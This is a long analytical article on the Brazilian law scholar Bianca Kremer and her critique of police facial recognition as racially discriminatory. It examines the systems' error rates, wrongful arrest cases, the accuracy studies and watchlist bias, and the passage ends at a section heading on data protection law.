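# Bianca Kremer on police facial recognition in Brazil and the campaign to ban it

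## Who Bianca Kremer is and how Brazilian police use facial recognition

Bianca Kremer is a Brazilian law scholar who works on racial discrimination by automated systems. Much of her work concerns police use of facial recognition, software that turns an image of a face into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. She argues that the technology deepens the criminalisation of Black Brazilians. When Ricci and Torres (2022) interviewed her for the magazine *ComCiência*, she said that even the software's errors affect people from a well-defined group, so the prosecution and mass imprisonment of Black people continue. Her main text on the subject is a 2022 article with Ramon Costa on artificial intelligence and the protection of vulnerable groups.

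Brazilian civil-society organisations are campaigning for a total ban on facial recognition in public security, under the slogan "Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira" ("Take my face out of your sights"), but state and city governments keep buying the systems.

### Kremer's career

Kremer worked in private law before she turned to police cameras. Her CV on Lattes (2023), Brazil's national register of academic CVs, lists a law degree from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro in 2013 and a master's in constitutional law from the Fluminense Federal University in 2016. She later taught contracts and inheritance at Fluminense as a substitute lecturer. She began publishing on race and technology together in 2019, with a book chapter on the Black woman as a "non-being" online. In 2020, as Brazil's general data protection law (the LGPD) came into force, she wrote an opinion piece on why data protection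 has to take account of race. The same year, she and the jurist Caitlin Mulholland published a chapter on who should pay when data processing breaches the principle of equality.

Mulholland also co-supervised her doctorate, which Kremer completed at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio) in 2021. The thesis title translates as "Law and technology in an Amefrican perspective: autonomy, algorithms and racial biases". The Brazilian thinker Lélia Gonzalez coined "Amefrican" to describe the shared experience of Black and Indigenous people across the Americas. The thesis examines how automated systems can perpetuate or increase racism and sexism, according to *Bianca Kremer*, her profile at Data for Black Lives, a United States organisation that later gave her a fellowship. Brazilians usually call this effect "algorithmic racism", a term that covers the data that go into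 a system and how people use it, as well as the code.

In 2021 she began teaching digital law at IDP, a private university with a law school in Brasília, and joined a line of research called "Public Security in the Age of Big Data" at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in Rio. From April 2021 to August 2022 she was a data-protection fellow at Coding Rights, a Brazilian feminist digital-rights organisation, working as a policy and advocacy adviser. In roughly the same months she taught the unit on race and gender in a course on facial recognition at another Rio institute, ITS Rio. Her article with Costa appeared in 2022. Her chapter with F. S. R. Silva on the proposed data protection law for criminal matters appeared in 2023 in a volume on facial recognition.

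So the article dates from a period when advocacy was part of her work, but that is no objection to its reasoning. Coding Rights also connects her indirectly to the ban campaign, although her fellowship there does not make the campaign coalition's statements hers. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Como participar das eleições para o CGI.br* (2026) lists Coding Rights among the 43 member organisations of the coalition that launched the campaign.

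Her academic projects have a slightly different aim. In 2022 she won a Google research award for a project on mitigating racial bias in algorithms and "building equitable and accountable AI in Brazil". Data for Black Lives describes her as developing anti-discrimination methods for applications that use biometric technologies, so she presumably expects at least some of those applications to stay in use. In the *ComCiência* interview, she also called for legal protection of minorities and more transparency.

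The CV dates from October 2023 because Kremer filed it when she ran for a seat on the Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br). The committee's 21 members come from government, business, academia and civil society. It issues guidelines and recommendations on the internet in Brazil and oversees the registration of .br addresses. Kremer won one of the four "third sector" (civil society) seats. Three ministers formalized her appointment in joint order 7.829, published in the federal gazette, the Diário Oficial da União (2024), on 26 January 2024, and her three-year term began that day. The seat is unpaid and gives her a public platform but no authority over the police.

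She still held that seat in June 2026. CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 19 de junho de 2026* (2026) lists her among the councillors present. About a week before that meeting, the government published the rules for choosing the next councillors, as Bucco (2026) reported in *Governo publica regras para eleições de 2026 do CGI.br*. Her term runs to January 2027.

Outside the committee, Kremer is an assistant professor and project leader at IDP. Her project at Data for Black Lives tries to estimate the economic losses that algorithmic racism causes in Brazil. She has also been a research fellow in Berlin, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Dr. Bianca Kremer Nogueira Corrêa*. In February 2024, she spoke at the University of Illinois about regulating AI and facial recognition in Brazil, as part of the School of Information Sciences' *Lemann Center Speaker Series* (2024).

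### From a camera to a police stop

The kind of police system Kremer criticises starts with an ordinary video camera in a public place. Software searches each frame for faces and crops them out. A neural network then converts each face into a template, typically a few hundred numbers. The network has been trained on a large collection of photographs to produce templates that are close together for pictures of the same person and far apart for pictures of different people. Poor light, a bad angle or an old reference photograph makes it less reliable at this.

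The software next compares the new template with every template on the watchlist, the police's list of wanted people, and gives each comparison a similarity score. If the best score reaches a threshold, the software raises an alert and shows an operator the two pictures. AlSur's *Mapeando o reconhecimento facial na América Latina*, a 2021 survey of nine countries, also describes captured faces being compared with a database under parameters in the software. Somebody has to choose those parameters, including the threshold. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also produces more false matches, alerts that link a person's face to somebody else's record.

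After an alert, the operator looks at the two faces and decides whether to send a patrol. The officers stop the person, ask for documents and check whether a warrant is in force. Because the documents can clear the person only after the stop, the operator's review is the only human check before armed officers approach someone in the street.

Even a correct match can lead police to stop someone on a warrant that a judge has withdrawn, because their copy of the warrant list may be out of date. A better algorithm would not prevent this. The risk is real in Brazil, where *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a report by CESeC, a public security research centre in Rio de Janeiro, and the DPU, the federal public defender's office, lists poor integration with national databases among the critical problems.

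Many people use facial recognition to unlock their phones. This is authentication, or one-to-one comparison, in which the software checks whether a face belongs to a specific person. Street cameras perform identification, or one-to-many comparison, which searches a whole database to find out who someone is. A Brazilian glossary from the Fundação Heinrich Böll (2024) makes the same distinction but calls authentication "verification".

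The distinction matters for error rates as well as for law. If the chance of a false match in a single comparison is *f*, and the watchlist has *N* faces, the probability of at least one false match for a passer-by who is not on the list is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. This is close to *N* × *f* while that product is small. (The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true of real faces.) In an invented example with *f* at one in a million and a list of 10,000, the risk of a phone unlocking for a stranger is one in a million, while the passer-by's risk of a false match is about one in a hundred. In a Carnival crowd of 100,000, that would mean around 1,000 false matches. If ten wanted people were in the crowd and the software caught them all, about one alert in a hundred would be correct. Operators can raise the threshold to reduce the number of false matches, and they have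 good reason to, because no patrol could follow up a thousand alerts. But a vendor's accuracy figure for one-to-one comparison is a very poor guide to how accurate a street camera's alerts will be.

Photographic recognition is different from facial recognition, though the similar names cause confusion. In photographic recognition, a victim or witness looks at photographs, on paper or on a screen, and picks out a suspect. Errors come from human memory or from how police chose and presented the pictures. Both practices can put an innocent Black man in jail, and Brazilian writers often treat facial recognition as a successor to photographic recognition. But a wrongful arrest that began with a witness picking someone from an album is not evidence about facial recognition software.

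### Bahia and Rio de Janeiro

These systems began to spread when Brazil hosted the football World Cup in 2014. In *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*, a report for the state news agency Agência Brasil, Rodrigues (2025) writes that the country has since become a vast field of digital surveillance, helped by the promise of easier identification of criminals. CESeC/DPU also date the expansion from 2014 and credit federal ordinance 793 of 2019 with consolidating it. The ordinance let states use national public-security funds for such equipment.

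The north-eastern state of Bahia was the first to use facial recognition on a large scale. About four in five of its residents are Black, a category that in Brazilian statistics combines the census groups *preto* (black) and *pardo* (brown). The state began using live facial recognition at the 2019 Carnival in its capital, Salvador. It still uses the technology at large events and has extended it to towns across the interior. *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)*, a paper by Transparência Brasil, which monitors public spending, puts the system's cost since 2019 at 600 million reais. *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a presentation by Pablo Nunes to the Chamber of Deputies, puts the cost of São Paulo's city programme, Smart Sampa, at 10 million reais a month, which would add up to 600 million in five years.

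Critics have stressed what else the money could buy. CESeC's monitoring project, O Panóptico, calculated that the 600 million could pay for 1,500 ambulances and 300 emergency care units, among other things. Nunes, who coordinates CESeC, pointed out that some of the Bahian municipalities with the new cameras lacked acceptable sanitation, and that in a few of them it reached fewer than 5% of households. In Goiás, in the centre-west, he found that the systems went to towns where 20% to 50% of public-school pupils had no internet access. These are fair points about priorities, though a state security secretary would answer that sewers come out of a different budget. The comparison also doesn't show whether the cameras harm Black residents more than white ones.

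Private companies run much of this technology. Transparência Brasil objects that firms with commercial interests, often foreign ones, hold sensitive biometric data on the population, and that the state comes to depend on them. CESeC/DPU also note the role of foreign companies and the lack of public reports and independent audits. This lack is the main obstacle for outsiders who want to know what threshold a given city uses or how many alerts its operators dismiss.

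Rio de Janeiro also started using facial recognition at Carnival in 2019, with a pilot of 28 cameras in Copacabana. Its systems then became more scattered than Bahia's. Each Brazilian state has two main police forces, a Military Police that patrols the streets and a Civil Police that investigates crimes. Brasil de Fato, drawing on an investigation by the news agency Agência Pública, reported that each force in Rio has its own facial recognition software. The reporters found that the protocols for handling images and data were highly flexible, that the two forces had not connected their information systems, and that no outside body exercised systematic control. The Baixada Fluminense, the belt of poorer municipalities around the capital, had another system, unconnected to the others. It belonged to a consortium of local governments that had been operating since 2018.

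The forces may use different watchlists and match thresholds. If an officer of one force clears someone whom the software mistook for a wanted person, nothing in this arrangement would pass the correction to the other force or to the next municipality. This fragmentation also makes facial recognition in Rio hard to study as a whole, because figures from one force may not hold for the other.

### How many projects there are

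Brazil has no official register of police facial recognition, and the national figures in circulation come from CESeC, through O Panóptico. Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* gives an earlier count, apparently from 2023, of 195 projects, with at least one in every state. There are three figures for 2025, two of which look like rival estimates because they reached Congress in separate presentations.

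| Source | Projects | People potentially under surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| CESeC/DPU, survey report of 2025 | 337 | 81 million |
| Rodrigues, position in April 2025 | 376 | almost 83 million |
| Nunes, presentation of 30 September 2025 | 442 | 87 million |

These counts are better read as successive versions of one list. CESeC adds projects as it learns of them, and its report with the public defenders uses an earlier version than Nunes's slides do. From the lowest count to the highest, the number of projects grew by 31%, but the number of people covered grew by only about 7%. Projects in the first count covered about 240,000 people on average, while the 105 later ones added about 57,000 each. Presumably most of the big cities were already on the list, so growth now comes from smaller towns and from second systems in places that already had one.

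CESeC counts a project as active even when it is still out to tender or in testing, so some of the 442 projects may not have working cameras yet. Some of the increase may also reflect better searching by the researchers. The projects could watch an estimated 87 million people, about two in five Brazilians, but nobody has counted how many faces the software actually scans. O Panóptico belongs to the coalition that wants the ban, but its count is still the most careful one available. The loose definition of "active" affects the size of the totals far more than the upward trend.

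That direction continued in April 2026, when the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul launched RS Atento, a programme that brings facial recognition into its public security. Silva and Corrêa have already examined the programme's risk of algorithmic racism in *Reconhecimento facial e racismo estrutural*. They had no results from the programme itself, so they based their argument on ambiguities in how the state presented it and on the record of opacity and error in such systems elsewhere in Brazil.

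## Wrongful arrests and the evidence of racial error

In the *ComCiência* interview, Kremer told Ricci and Torres that facial recognition makes more mistakes with Black faces because white people produce it. She said international studies, which she did not name, show a much lower success rate for Black people than for white people. She added that Brazil buys technology from the global North and uses it on different faces, in a society with different power relations.

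A low success rate would not by itself put innocent people in jail, because software that fails to recognise a wanted man raises no alert. Kremer's argument needs both a higher rate of false matches for Black people and cases in which police acted on a false match. Such cases could occur without the higher rate. In a mostly Black city, most of the innocent people police pursued would be Black even if the software were equally inaccurate for everyone.

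### The two arrests in Costa and Kremer

Costa and Kremer (2022), in *Inteligência artificial e discriminação*, name two Black men whom Brazilian police wrongly arrested. José Domingos Leitão, a bricklayer in the north-eastern state of Piauí, woke in the small hours to civil police shouting and kicking at his door. A facial recognition program had mistaken him for the perpetrator of a crime in Brasília, some 1,200 km away. In an opinion piece for Brasil de Fato, the lawyers José Vitor and Patrícia Teodósio add that he lived in Ilha Grande and that the officers belonged to the Civil Police of the Federal District, which contains Brasília.

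Costa and Kremer date the arrest to December 2021, but it may have happened earlier, because their source is a news video of 15 December whose headline already describes an innocent man living with trauma. They and the headline both attribute the arrest to a facial recognition error, and neither account mentions a witness picking him out.

The case supports Kremer's argument, though it probably didn't involve street cameras. The police went to Leitão's home, so investigators had presumably run a picture of a suspect against a database and got his name back. With that kind of search, they have days to check a match, rather than the minutes a camera alert allows. They could have checked whether Leitão, a bricklayer from Piauí, had been in Brasília at all.

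The other man is Raoni Lázaro Barbosa, a data scientist at IBM. Police arrested him at the gate of his house as an alleged member of a militia in Duque de Caxias. Militias are armed groups that control parts of greater Rio. Costa and Kremer date the arrest to September 2021. But the UOL report they cite is from 9 September, and according to its headline, the police had admitted their mistake and he was free after 22 days in jail. He must therefore have been arrested around the middle of August.

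Software probably had nothing to do with Barbosa's arrest. Costa and Kremer present him as a victim of automated policing, but two pages earlier they list "a data scientist" among Black men whom police jailed after photographic recognition, which they rightly say is done by people, not machines. They took that list from an article by Hellen Guimarães in the magazine *piauí*, and the data scientist is almost certainly Barbosa. The magazine's headline called these cases errors of "reconhecimento facial" (facial recognition), which may be why Costa and Kremer put him in both categories.

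Leitão is therefore the only person named in the article whose arrest is evidence about the software. Barbosa's arrest instead fits their claim that police already misidentify Black men from photographs and that facial recognition is likely to make such errors more common. They also mention arrests during the 2019 Carnival that looked like successes: a man wanted for homicide in Salvador, and four people whom the pilot cameras identified in Rio.

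### Stops in Aracaju, Rio and Bahia

*Risks of Facial Recognition Technologies* (The Brasilians, 2025) describes a clearer case from after the article, in which the source of the error is hardly in doubt because the police named it themselves. In April 2024, João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old Black personal trainer, was watching the final of the Sergipe state football championship in Aracaju, the state capital. Military Police officers took him from the stands to a room, searched him roughly, questioned him and checked all his documents before telling him that the stadium's facial recognition system had identified him as a fugitive. Bastos described the episode on social media, and the reaction led the Sergipe government to suspend the Military Police's use of the technology. By then, they had reportedly used it to detain more than ten people.

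Police in Rio and Natan Silva, a 24-year-old logistics assistant, disagree about what happened when they stopped him on 17 April 2024. Three military police officers walked into a dental clinic in Bonsucesso, in the north of the city, and asked for him. Silva told Agência Pública, whose investigation Brasil de Fato published, that they held a gun to his back, said there was a warrant for him and put him in a patrol car. He said that after several phone calls they showed him a picture of the man they wanted, who had an injured head, and accepted that Silva was not that man. According to Silva, one officer pointed to a camera near the station and said facial recognition had identified Silva as a criminal.

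The Military Police replied that their control centre had found no record of an alert in Bonsucesso on 17 April. Both accounts may be true. The officers had also shown Silva a picture of himself that seemed about a week old, so an alert could have come on an earlier day.

Agência Pública found other cases in Rio. The state legislature's human rights commission helped a Black psychologist whom police had wrongly identified as a criminal. On New Year's Eve, police detained a woman and then released her because their warrant register was out of date, not because of a false match. The Military Police described their safeguards as three filters: staff review the video, officers stop the person in the street, and a police station confirms the identity and the warrant.

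In 2019, the facial recognition system in Feira de Santana, Bahia's second-largest city, produced 903 alerts, which led to 18 served warrants and 15 arrests, according to Brasil de Fato. More than 96% of the alerts led to neither. These were not necessarily all false matches, since operators may have dismissed some correct alerts and patrols may have lost people in the crowd. The figures don't include race. São Paulo's system, which has 40,000 cameras, has also led to mistaken arrests, TPI Media Group reported.

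CESeC has counted 24 cases between 2019 and April 2025 in which it says facial recognition failed. That is surely an undercount, because researchers can find an error only after it reaches the press or a lawyer, and most people whom police release within minutes don't publicize it.

Rodrigues quotes CESeC and the federal public defenders as saying that more than half of police stops prompted by facial recognition rested on a mistaken identification. *Reconhecimento Facial*, a 2026 study of data from Rio's Military Police, found that such stops captured wanted people at a far higher rate than ordinary ones, but concluded that the technology and its databases needed adjustment. Both findings could be true, because ordinary stops seldom turn up a fugitive, and a method that is wrong more than half the time may still do much better. Neither finding shows whether the errors disproportionately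 affect Black people.

### What the accuracy tests measured

As evidence of racial error, Costa and Kremer rely mainly on a 2017 TED talk in which Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed software that could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. This is a real defect, but software cannot issue an alert for a face it does not detect. Costa and Kremer also cite an open letter in which the human rights organisation Article 19 and about 170 other signatories wrote that facial recognition systems are less accurate for darker skin.

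Costa and Kremer also mention *Gender Shades*, the project Buolamwini was developing at the time. She and Timnit Gebru published the results in 2018. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each face by skin type. They had commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classify each face as male or female. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

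*Gender Shades* tested gender classification. It did not test identification or use a watchlist. A program can label a woman as a man and still match her correctly with her own photograph. Brasil de Fato nevertheless reported that facial recognition software had failed to *identify* Black women 34.7% of the time, and this mistake is common. Costa and Kremer write that the study found the technologies extremely effective at singling out Black people for negative results, which *Gender Shades* did not examine. The figures are also old. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, all three companies had sharply reduced their errors on darker-skinned women.

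A study that Kremer and Costa do not cite provides much better evidence for her premise. In 2019 Patrick Grother and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a test of 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs that measured false matches directly. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced false matches for African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as for white faces, though the results varied widely between algorithms. This is probably the source of the "10 to 100 times" figure that Rodrigues takes from CESeC and the public defenders, who credit it to international research.

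NIST found higher rates of false matches for African American women in one-to-many searches, the kind that police cameras perform, but a few algorithms showed no detectable racial difference. Failures to recognise the right person varied much less between groups than false matches did. Kremer stressed the lower success rate in the interview, but her argument about wrongful arrests depends on the larger difference in false matches.

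NIST's results also partly support her explanation. Algorithms from China did comparatively well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used in training matter a great deal. Yasmin Curzi, a law professor at FGV, likewise says that developers train these systems mainly on white faces. But "the global North" is an awkward label for Brazil's suppliers. Agência Pública found that Rio's Military Police were using Russian software from NTech Lab on Chinese cameras, and a researcher at O Panóptico said that the Baixada Fluminense used a system from the Chinese firm Dahua. A developer's nationality is a poor guide to how well its system works on Black Brazilian faces.

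The gap has narrowed in the best algorithms but persists in police use. In December 2025 the British government published a National Physical Laboratory test of the software British police use to search their national database of custody photographs. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database still returned a match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The government said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias.

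Whether a racial difference appears can depend on the match threshold. In 2023 the same laboratory tested the live cameras of London's Metropolitan Police and found no significant racial difference at the force's usual threshold, but more false matches of Black people at a lower one. Nunes told the Chamber of Deputies in September 2025 that studies from that year showed biases persisting despite technical progress. The British test of the custody database supports his claim for at least one system in use. Salvador and Rio may use other algorithms and thresholds.

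### The 151 arrests and the 58 errors

Brazilian debate relies more on a count of arrests by the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network of research groups that CESeC runs, than on laboratory tests. In 2019 the network searched the press and police channels for arrests involving facial recognition. By October it had found 151 in four states. Bahia accounted for 51.7% of them, Rio de Janeiro for 37.1%, Santa Catarina for 7.3% and Paraíba for 3.3%, according to Brasil de Fato. The network reported that 90.5% of the people arrested were Black. Costa and Kremer don't use this figure, but many other critics do.

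The researchers knew the person's race in only 42 of the 151 cases, as The Rio Times' *Under growing criticism facial recognition reaches 20 states in Brazil* noted, so the percentage represents 38 people. The same article mistakenly described all 151 as people "arrested without reason". The network's total includes arrests made on a valid warrant after a correct match, as well as any wrongful ones.

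Black people seem over-represented among those arrested, since 90.5% is higher than their share of the population in these states. *Pele alvo*, a report on police killings (Ramos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), puts that share at 76.3% in Bahia and 51.7% in Rio. Weighting the two states by their numbers of arrests gives about 66%. Even if every resident of Santa Catarina and Paraíba were Black, the figure for all four states would only rise to about 70%. The size of the excess is less certain, because the 42 cases are not a random sample. If most of them came from Bahia, the right comparison would be nearer 76%. The people filmed in Salvador's metro and bus stations also differ from the state's population as a whole. According to Rápido no Ar, a later tally for 2019 found 184 arrests, and again more than 90% of those arrested were Black.

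The software could produce an excess of this size without making any errors, for instance if police records already contain a disproportionate number of Black people. Ramos and colleagues found a racial disparity in police killings, where no algorithm selected the victims. Among people killed by Rio's police in 2021 whose race was recorded, 87.3% were Black. Nunes, who helped coordinate the network, told Brasil de Fato that facial recognition was speeding up a system that had long punished Black people more than white people. He did not present the 90.5% as an error rate. The offences struck him as much as the race of those arrested, since drug dealing and petty robbery made up almost half of the cases.

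Another popular figure, 58 errors in Rio with 80% Black victims, counts mistakes in recognizing suspects from photographs at police stations, not mistakes by cameras. Vitor and Teodósio cite it in their opinion piece as evidence that facial recognition cameras concentrate their errors on Black people. In the justification for a bill, Rio state deputy Renata Souza (2024) traces the figure to the state public defenders, who in September 2020 reported 58 errors in 47 criminal cases. They knew the race of 50 of the accused, of whom 80% were Black, and in 86% of the cases the courts had ordered pre-trial detention. These errors are strong evidence against photographic recognition and should be grouped with Barbosa's arrest.

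### What a percentage can show about bias

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 80,000 of them Black and 20,000 white. The software checks each person against the whole watchlist and falsely matches one in every 10,000 people in either group. There will be ten false alerts, eight of them on Black people. If the camera also finds four people who are wanted, ten of the 14 alerts are wrong. A majority of mistaken alerts, like the one CESeC and the public defenders report, is therefore possible even if the software is equally accurate for both groups.

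Now suppose the software is worse with Black faces, with one false match per 8,000 Black passers-by and one per 20,000 white passers-by.

| | Equal error rates | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts on Black people | 8 | 10 |
| False alerts on white people | 2 | 1 |
| Black share of false alerts | 80% | 91% |
| Risk for a Black passer-by, relative to a white one | 1 | 2.5 |

If the error rates are equal, 80% of the people wrongly flagged are Black, even though a Black passer-by runs the same risk as a white one. If the error rate is two and a half times as high for Black people, their share of false alerts rises by only 11 points, to 91%. The Black share of false alerts is *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*), where *p* is the Black share of passers-by and *r* is the ratio of the Black error rate to the white one. When *p* is 0.8, even a tenfold difference in error rates would raise the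 share only to about 98%.

The share is more informative where fewer passers-by are Black. In a crowd with the racial mix of Rio state, equal error rates would put about 52% of false alerts on Black people, and a ratio of 2.5 would put about 73% on them. The comparison requires a count of false alerts, so the 90.5% from the network's arrests can't be used to calculate *r*, because those arrests include correct matches as well as wrong ones.

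The small number of known failures makes it even harder to tell whether error rates differ by race. If all 24 failures on CESeC's list had come from the invented city, the expected number of Black victims would be about 19 with equal error rates and about 22 with the unequal rates, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Control-room logs could supply many more false alerts if operators record which ones they dismiss and why, but researchers would still have to estimate the racial mix of the people who walked past the cameras.

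## Why she holds that better accuracy would not be enough

Part of Kremer's case against police facial recognition does not depend on error rates. In their article, Costa and Kremer cite Article 19's open letter for the claim that technical improvements will not remove the threat to human rights. In a talk on 3 September 2021, Kremer refused to call the racial pattern in arrests a "system error", describing it instead as the "naturalisation of barbarity" with new equipment. Brito Cruz and Simão (2022) published the talk in *Direitos fundamentais e processo penal na era digital*, a volume from the Brazilian research centre InternetLab.

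Kremer does not set out in one place her argument that software that made fewer mistakes would still do harm, but the talk, the article and the *ComCiência* interview together make it fairly clear. Brazilian police have long pursued Black people more than white people, so their records contain a disproportionate number of Black people, and outsiders cannot inspect how the police compile those records. Software that looks for the people in them will therefore pick out mostly Black people when it works, and its mistakes will fall on the same group. Mostly white developers build the software, and Brazil imports it from the global North although it was not designed for Brazilian society.

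In the interview with Ricci and Torres, she made this point with a play on words. She said that the technology, even when it errs, is "hitting someone" from a well-defined group. The Portuguese verb *acertar* means both to hit a target and to be right, so she was also saying that it gets somebody right.

Kremer's idea of algorithmic racism is broad. On the account she gives in the talk and the interview, even a system with no measurable racial bias could be part of the problem if police used it with a racially skewed list. *Inteligência Artificial e Discriminação Racial no Brasil* (Silva and Silva, 2024) cites *Racismo Algorítmico*, a 2023 text Kremer wrote with Pablo Nunes and Thallita Lima for CESeC, on how biased algorithms put racial oppression into practice.

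### From slavery to the watchlist

Kremer traces the skewed records to slavery and its aftermath. Brazil abolished slavery in 1888 and became a republic in 1889. In her account, landowners had no interest in paying wages to people they had owned a year earlier, and later industry also left out Black and Indigenous people. Elites who feared a revolution like Haiti's kept watch over Black people's religion and leisure. This surveillance later moved from private estates to public institutions, and she sees facial recognition as its latest form. She said Black Brazilians have never had freedom without "the bonds of surveillance".

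This history makes skewed police records likely, but it can't show how skewed a particular watchlist is today. As recent evidence, Kremer cited the finding that 90.5% of people arrested with facial recognition were Black. She described them as the people a system had "mapped and diagnosed", although the count covered only arrests. The figure supports her claim about selection better than it would support a claim about error, because her claim concerns people the system matched correctly. Nunes later told Rápido no Ar that the profile had become more pronounced, with a focus on young Black people held for non-violent crimes. By then, his centre had found 509 arrests between 2019 and 2022.

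This kind of skew can also grow. *Segurança pública na era do Big Data* (Bottino, Vargas and Prates, 2023), an FGV study whose researchers included Kremer, discusses what the American legal scholar Bernard Harcourt calls the ratchet effect. If police concentrate on one group, they record more of its offences, and the records then seem to justify concentrating on it further.

In a hypothetical city, half the residents are Black and half are white, and both groups break the law equally often. Police have pursued Black offenders more, so their watchlist has 700 Black people and 300 white people. If wanted people from both groups pass the cameras equally often, 70% of the people arrested would be Black even if the software never made a mistake. The cameras would help police act on the list without making it more unequal, so more people would go to jail in the same proportions. In that sense,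 Kremer is right that the technology can deepen criminalisation without making errors.

False matches would also reflect the list's racial makeup, because software mostly confuses people who look alike. Suppose it confuses Black and white people only with others of the same race, and the chance of a false match is one in a million per comparison for both groups. With 700 Black faces and 300 white faces on the list, a Black passer-by's risk of a false match would be about 7 in 10,000, and a white passer-by's about 3 in 10,000.

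If the developer then cut the error rate tenfold, the risks would fall to 7 and 3 in 100,000. That would be a large gain, sparing nine in ten of the innocent people the software used to flag, but a Black passer-by would still face 2.3 times the risk of a white one. The real effect would be weaker, because racial categories in Brazil have no sharp boundaries and software sometimes confuses people across them. Kremer does not make this argument in any of her three texts, though it is probably the best reason to believe her claim that errors fall on the same group.

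### What outsiders can't see

It is not known how closely real watchlists resemble the invented one. Costa and Kremer use the term "black box" for the conditions in which public bodies produce, store and update these databases. They also say that the supply contracts lack transparency and that outsiders don't know for certain which criteria the software uses to match faces. CESeC and the DPU also found no common standards between states, so even with a full answer from Bahia, we would know little about Rio.

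Objections about data have held back a police technology before. *Racialidade(s), tecnologia(s) e vulnerabilidade(s)*, by Yamaguti and Kominek, draws on Kremer's 2023 CESeC text to describe CrimeRadar, a tool meant to forecast when and where crimes would happen. In 2021 the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, invited applications for a free trial, but it suspended the call that same year after civil-society groups objected that they could not tell what data the forecasts used or where the data came from.

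Secrecy is a good reason to distrust a watchlist, but it isn't evidence that the list is skewed. While the lists stay secret, Kremer can't prove her premise that they are skewed, nor can the police rebut it. The police could settle much of the question by publishing the racial make-up of their lists, so the missing evidence should count against them more than against her.

### Warrants, witnesses and officers

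A police force could reply that it uses the cameras only to find people wanted on a court warrant, and that because a judge has approved each warrant, patrol officers have less discretion than in an ordinary street stop. Kremer does not answer this objection in the article, the interview or the talk.

Yamaguti and Kominek do answer it, arguing that Brazil's national database of arrest warrants, which the National Justice Council runs, only appears neutral because it reflects the selectivity of the criminal justice system. They note that 69.1% of prisoners in 2023 were Black, compared with 55.9% of the population. On those figures, a Black Brazilian is about 1.8 times as likely to be in prison as other Brazilians. But prisoners are not the same people as those with outstanding warrants, and the gap may partly reflect poverty and differences in offending as well as the choices of police and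 judges. The figures make it likely that the warrant list is skewed, but they don't show that it is more skewed than an officer's own choice of whom to stop, which is the comparison a defender of the cameras would want.

Photographic recognition creates a worse problem with warrants. Suppose a witness wrongly picks a Black man from a police album and a judge orders his detention. His face goes on the watchlist, a camera correctly matches him, and an officer checks his documents and confirms that he is the man in the warrant. An innocent man goes to jail even though neither the software nor the officer made a mistake, and better software would only have found him sooner. This could easily happen in Rio, where courts had ordered pre-trial detention in most of the mistaken photographic identifications that the state public defenders reported. In the InternetLab volume that Brito Cruz and Simão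 edited, the law scholar Felipe Freitas says a photographic identification is often the only evidence behind a conviction.

Costa and Kremer expect facial recognition to multiply such errors because machines reflect the perceptions of the people who make them and the way the databases that feed them are treated. This comes close to the point, but they do not describe how a witness's mistake could reach a watchlist. That explanation would support their conclusion better than the one they give.

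The failures of photographic recognition can also be used to argue for the software, which may well be better than a frightened witness at identifying someone from a picture. Costa and Kremer don't compare the two methods' error rates. The comparison matters less for street cameras, which don't replace the witness because they search for people the police have already named.

Police also say that an officer checks each alert. In their article, Costa and Kremer come closest to answering this when they discuss article 20 of the LGPD, which lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing. They want a human to carry out that review. This is in tension with their argument that state agents already see Black men as suspects. The right also covers only fully automated decisions, so it would hardly help someone if an officer had approved the alert against them.

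They give a better reply elsewhere in the article, where they write that letting algorithms pick out suspects makes selective policing look neutral. If they are right, an officer may trust an alert more than a colleague's hunch, and a judge may ask fewer questions about the stop. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence from control rooms or courts.

### Who builds the software

In the interview, Kremer attributed the errors to white developers, who have not experienced violence in the way Black people have. This is a weaker explanation than training data and image quality, which engineers can measure and improve whatever their race. The explanations overlap, since people choose which faces to collect and in what light to test the cameras, and poor image quality can result from decisions about whose faces matter. Yamaguti and Kominek cite an older example from the American sociologist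 Ruha Benjamin, in which Kodak developed its film with white skin as the standard, and the film lost detail in pictures of Black models.

Kremer made the point better in her talk, where she said that biases come from a social order that Brazil inherited, not from the minds of prejudiced people "born with a bad spirit." Her structural argument doesn't depend on the claim about white developers, because flawless software written by a Black Brazilian team would still identify the people on the same watchlist.

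### Trans people

Kremer also told Ricci and Torres that these technologies reproduce binary categories, expose trans people to more violence than other people when systems identify or authenticate them, and can block their access to products and places. On this subject, Costa and Kremer rely on Silva and Varon's *Reconhecimento facial no setor público e identidades trans* (2021), a Coding Rights study of facial recognition in the public sector. Costa and Kremer also argue that the LGPD should protect gender identity as sensitive data, although the law does not list it.

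The claim about access is easier to defend. A person who has transitioned may no longer resemble the photograph on an official document, so a one-to-one check against it can fail and lock them out of a service. If a police camera failed to match them in the same way, it would produce no alert. Software can also match a face without classifying it as male or female, though some video systems add that label so operators can search by appearance.

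In policing, the greater danger probably comes from the stop, when an officer sees a name or photograph that does not fit the person. Costa and Kremer cite a count of 175 murders of trans women and *travestis* (a Latin American transfeminine identity) in Brazil in 2020, 78% of them Black. That explains why hostile attention is so dangerous for them, but it is not evidence about facial recognition.

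### The gap in data protection law

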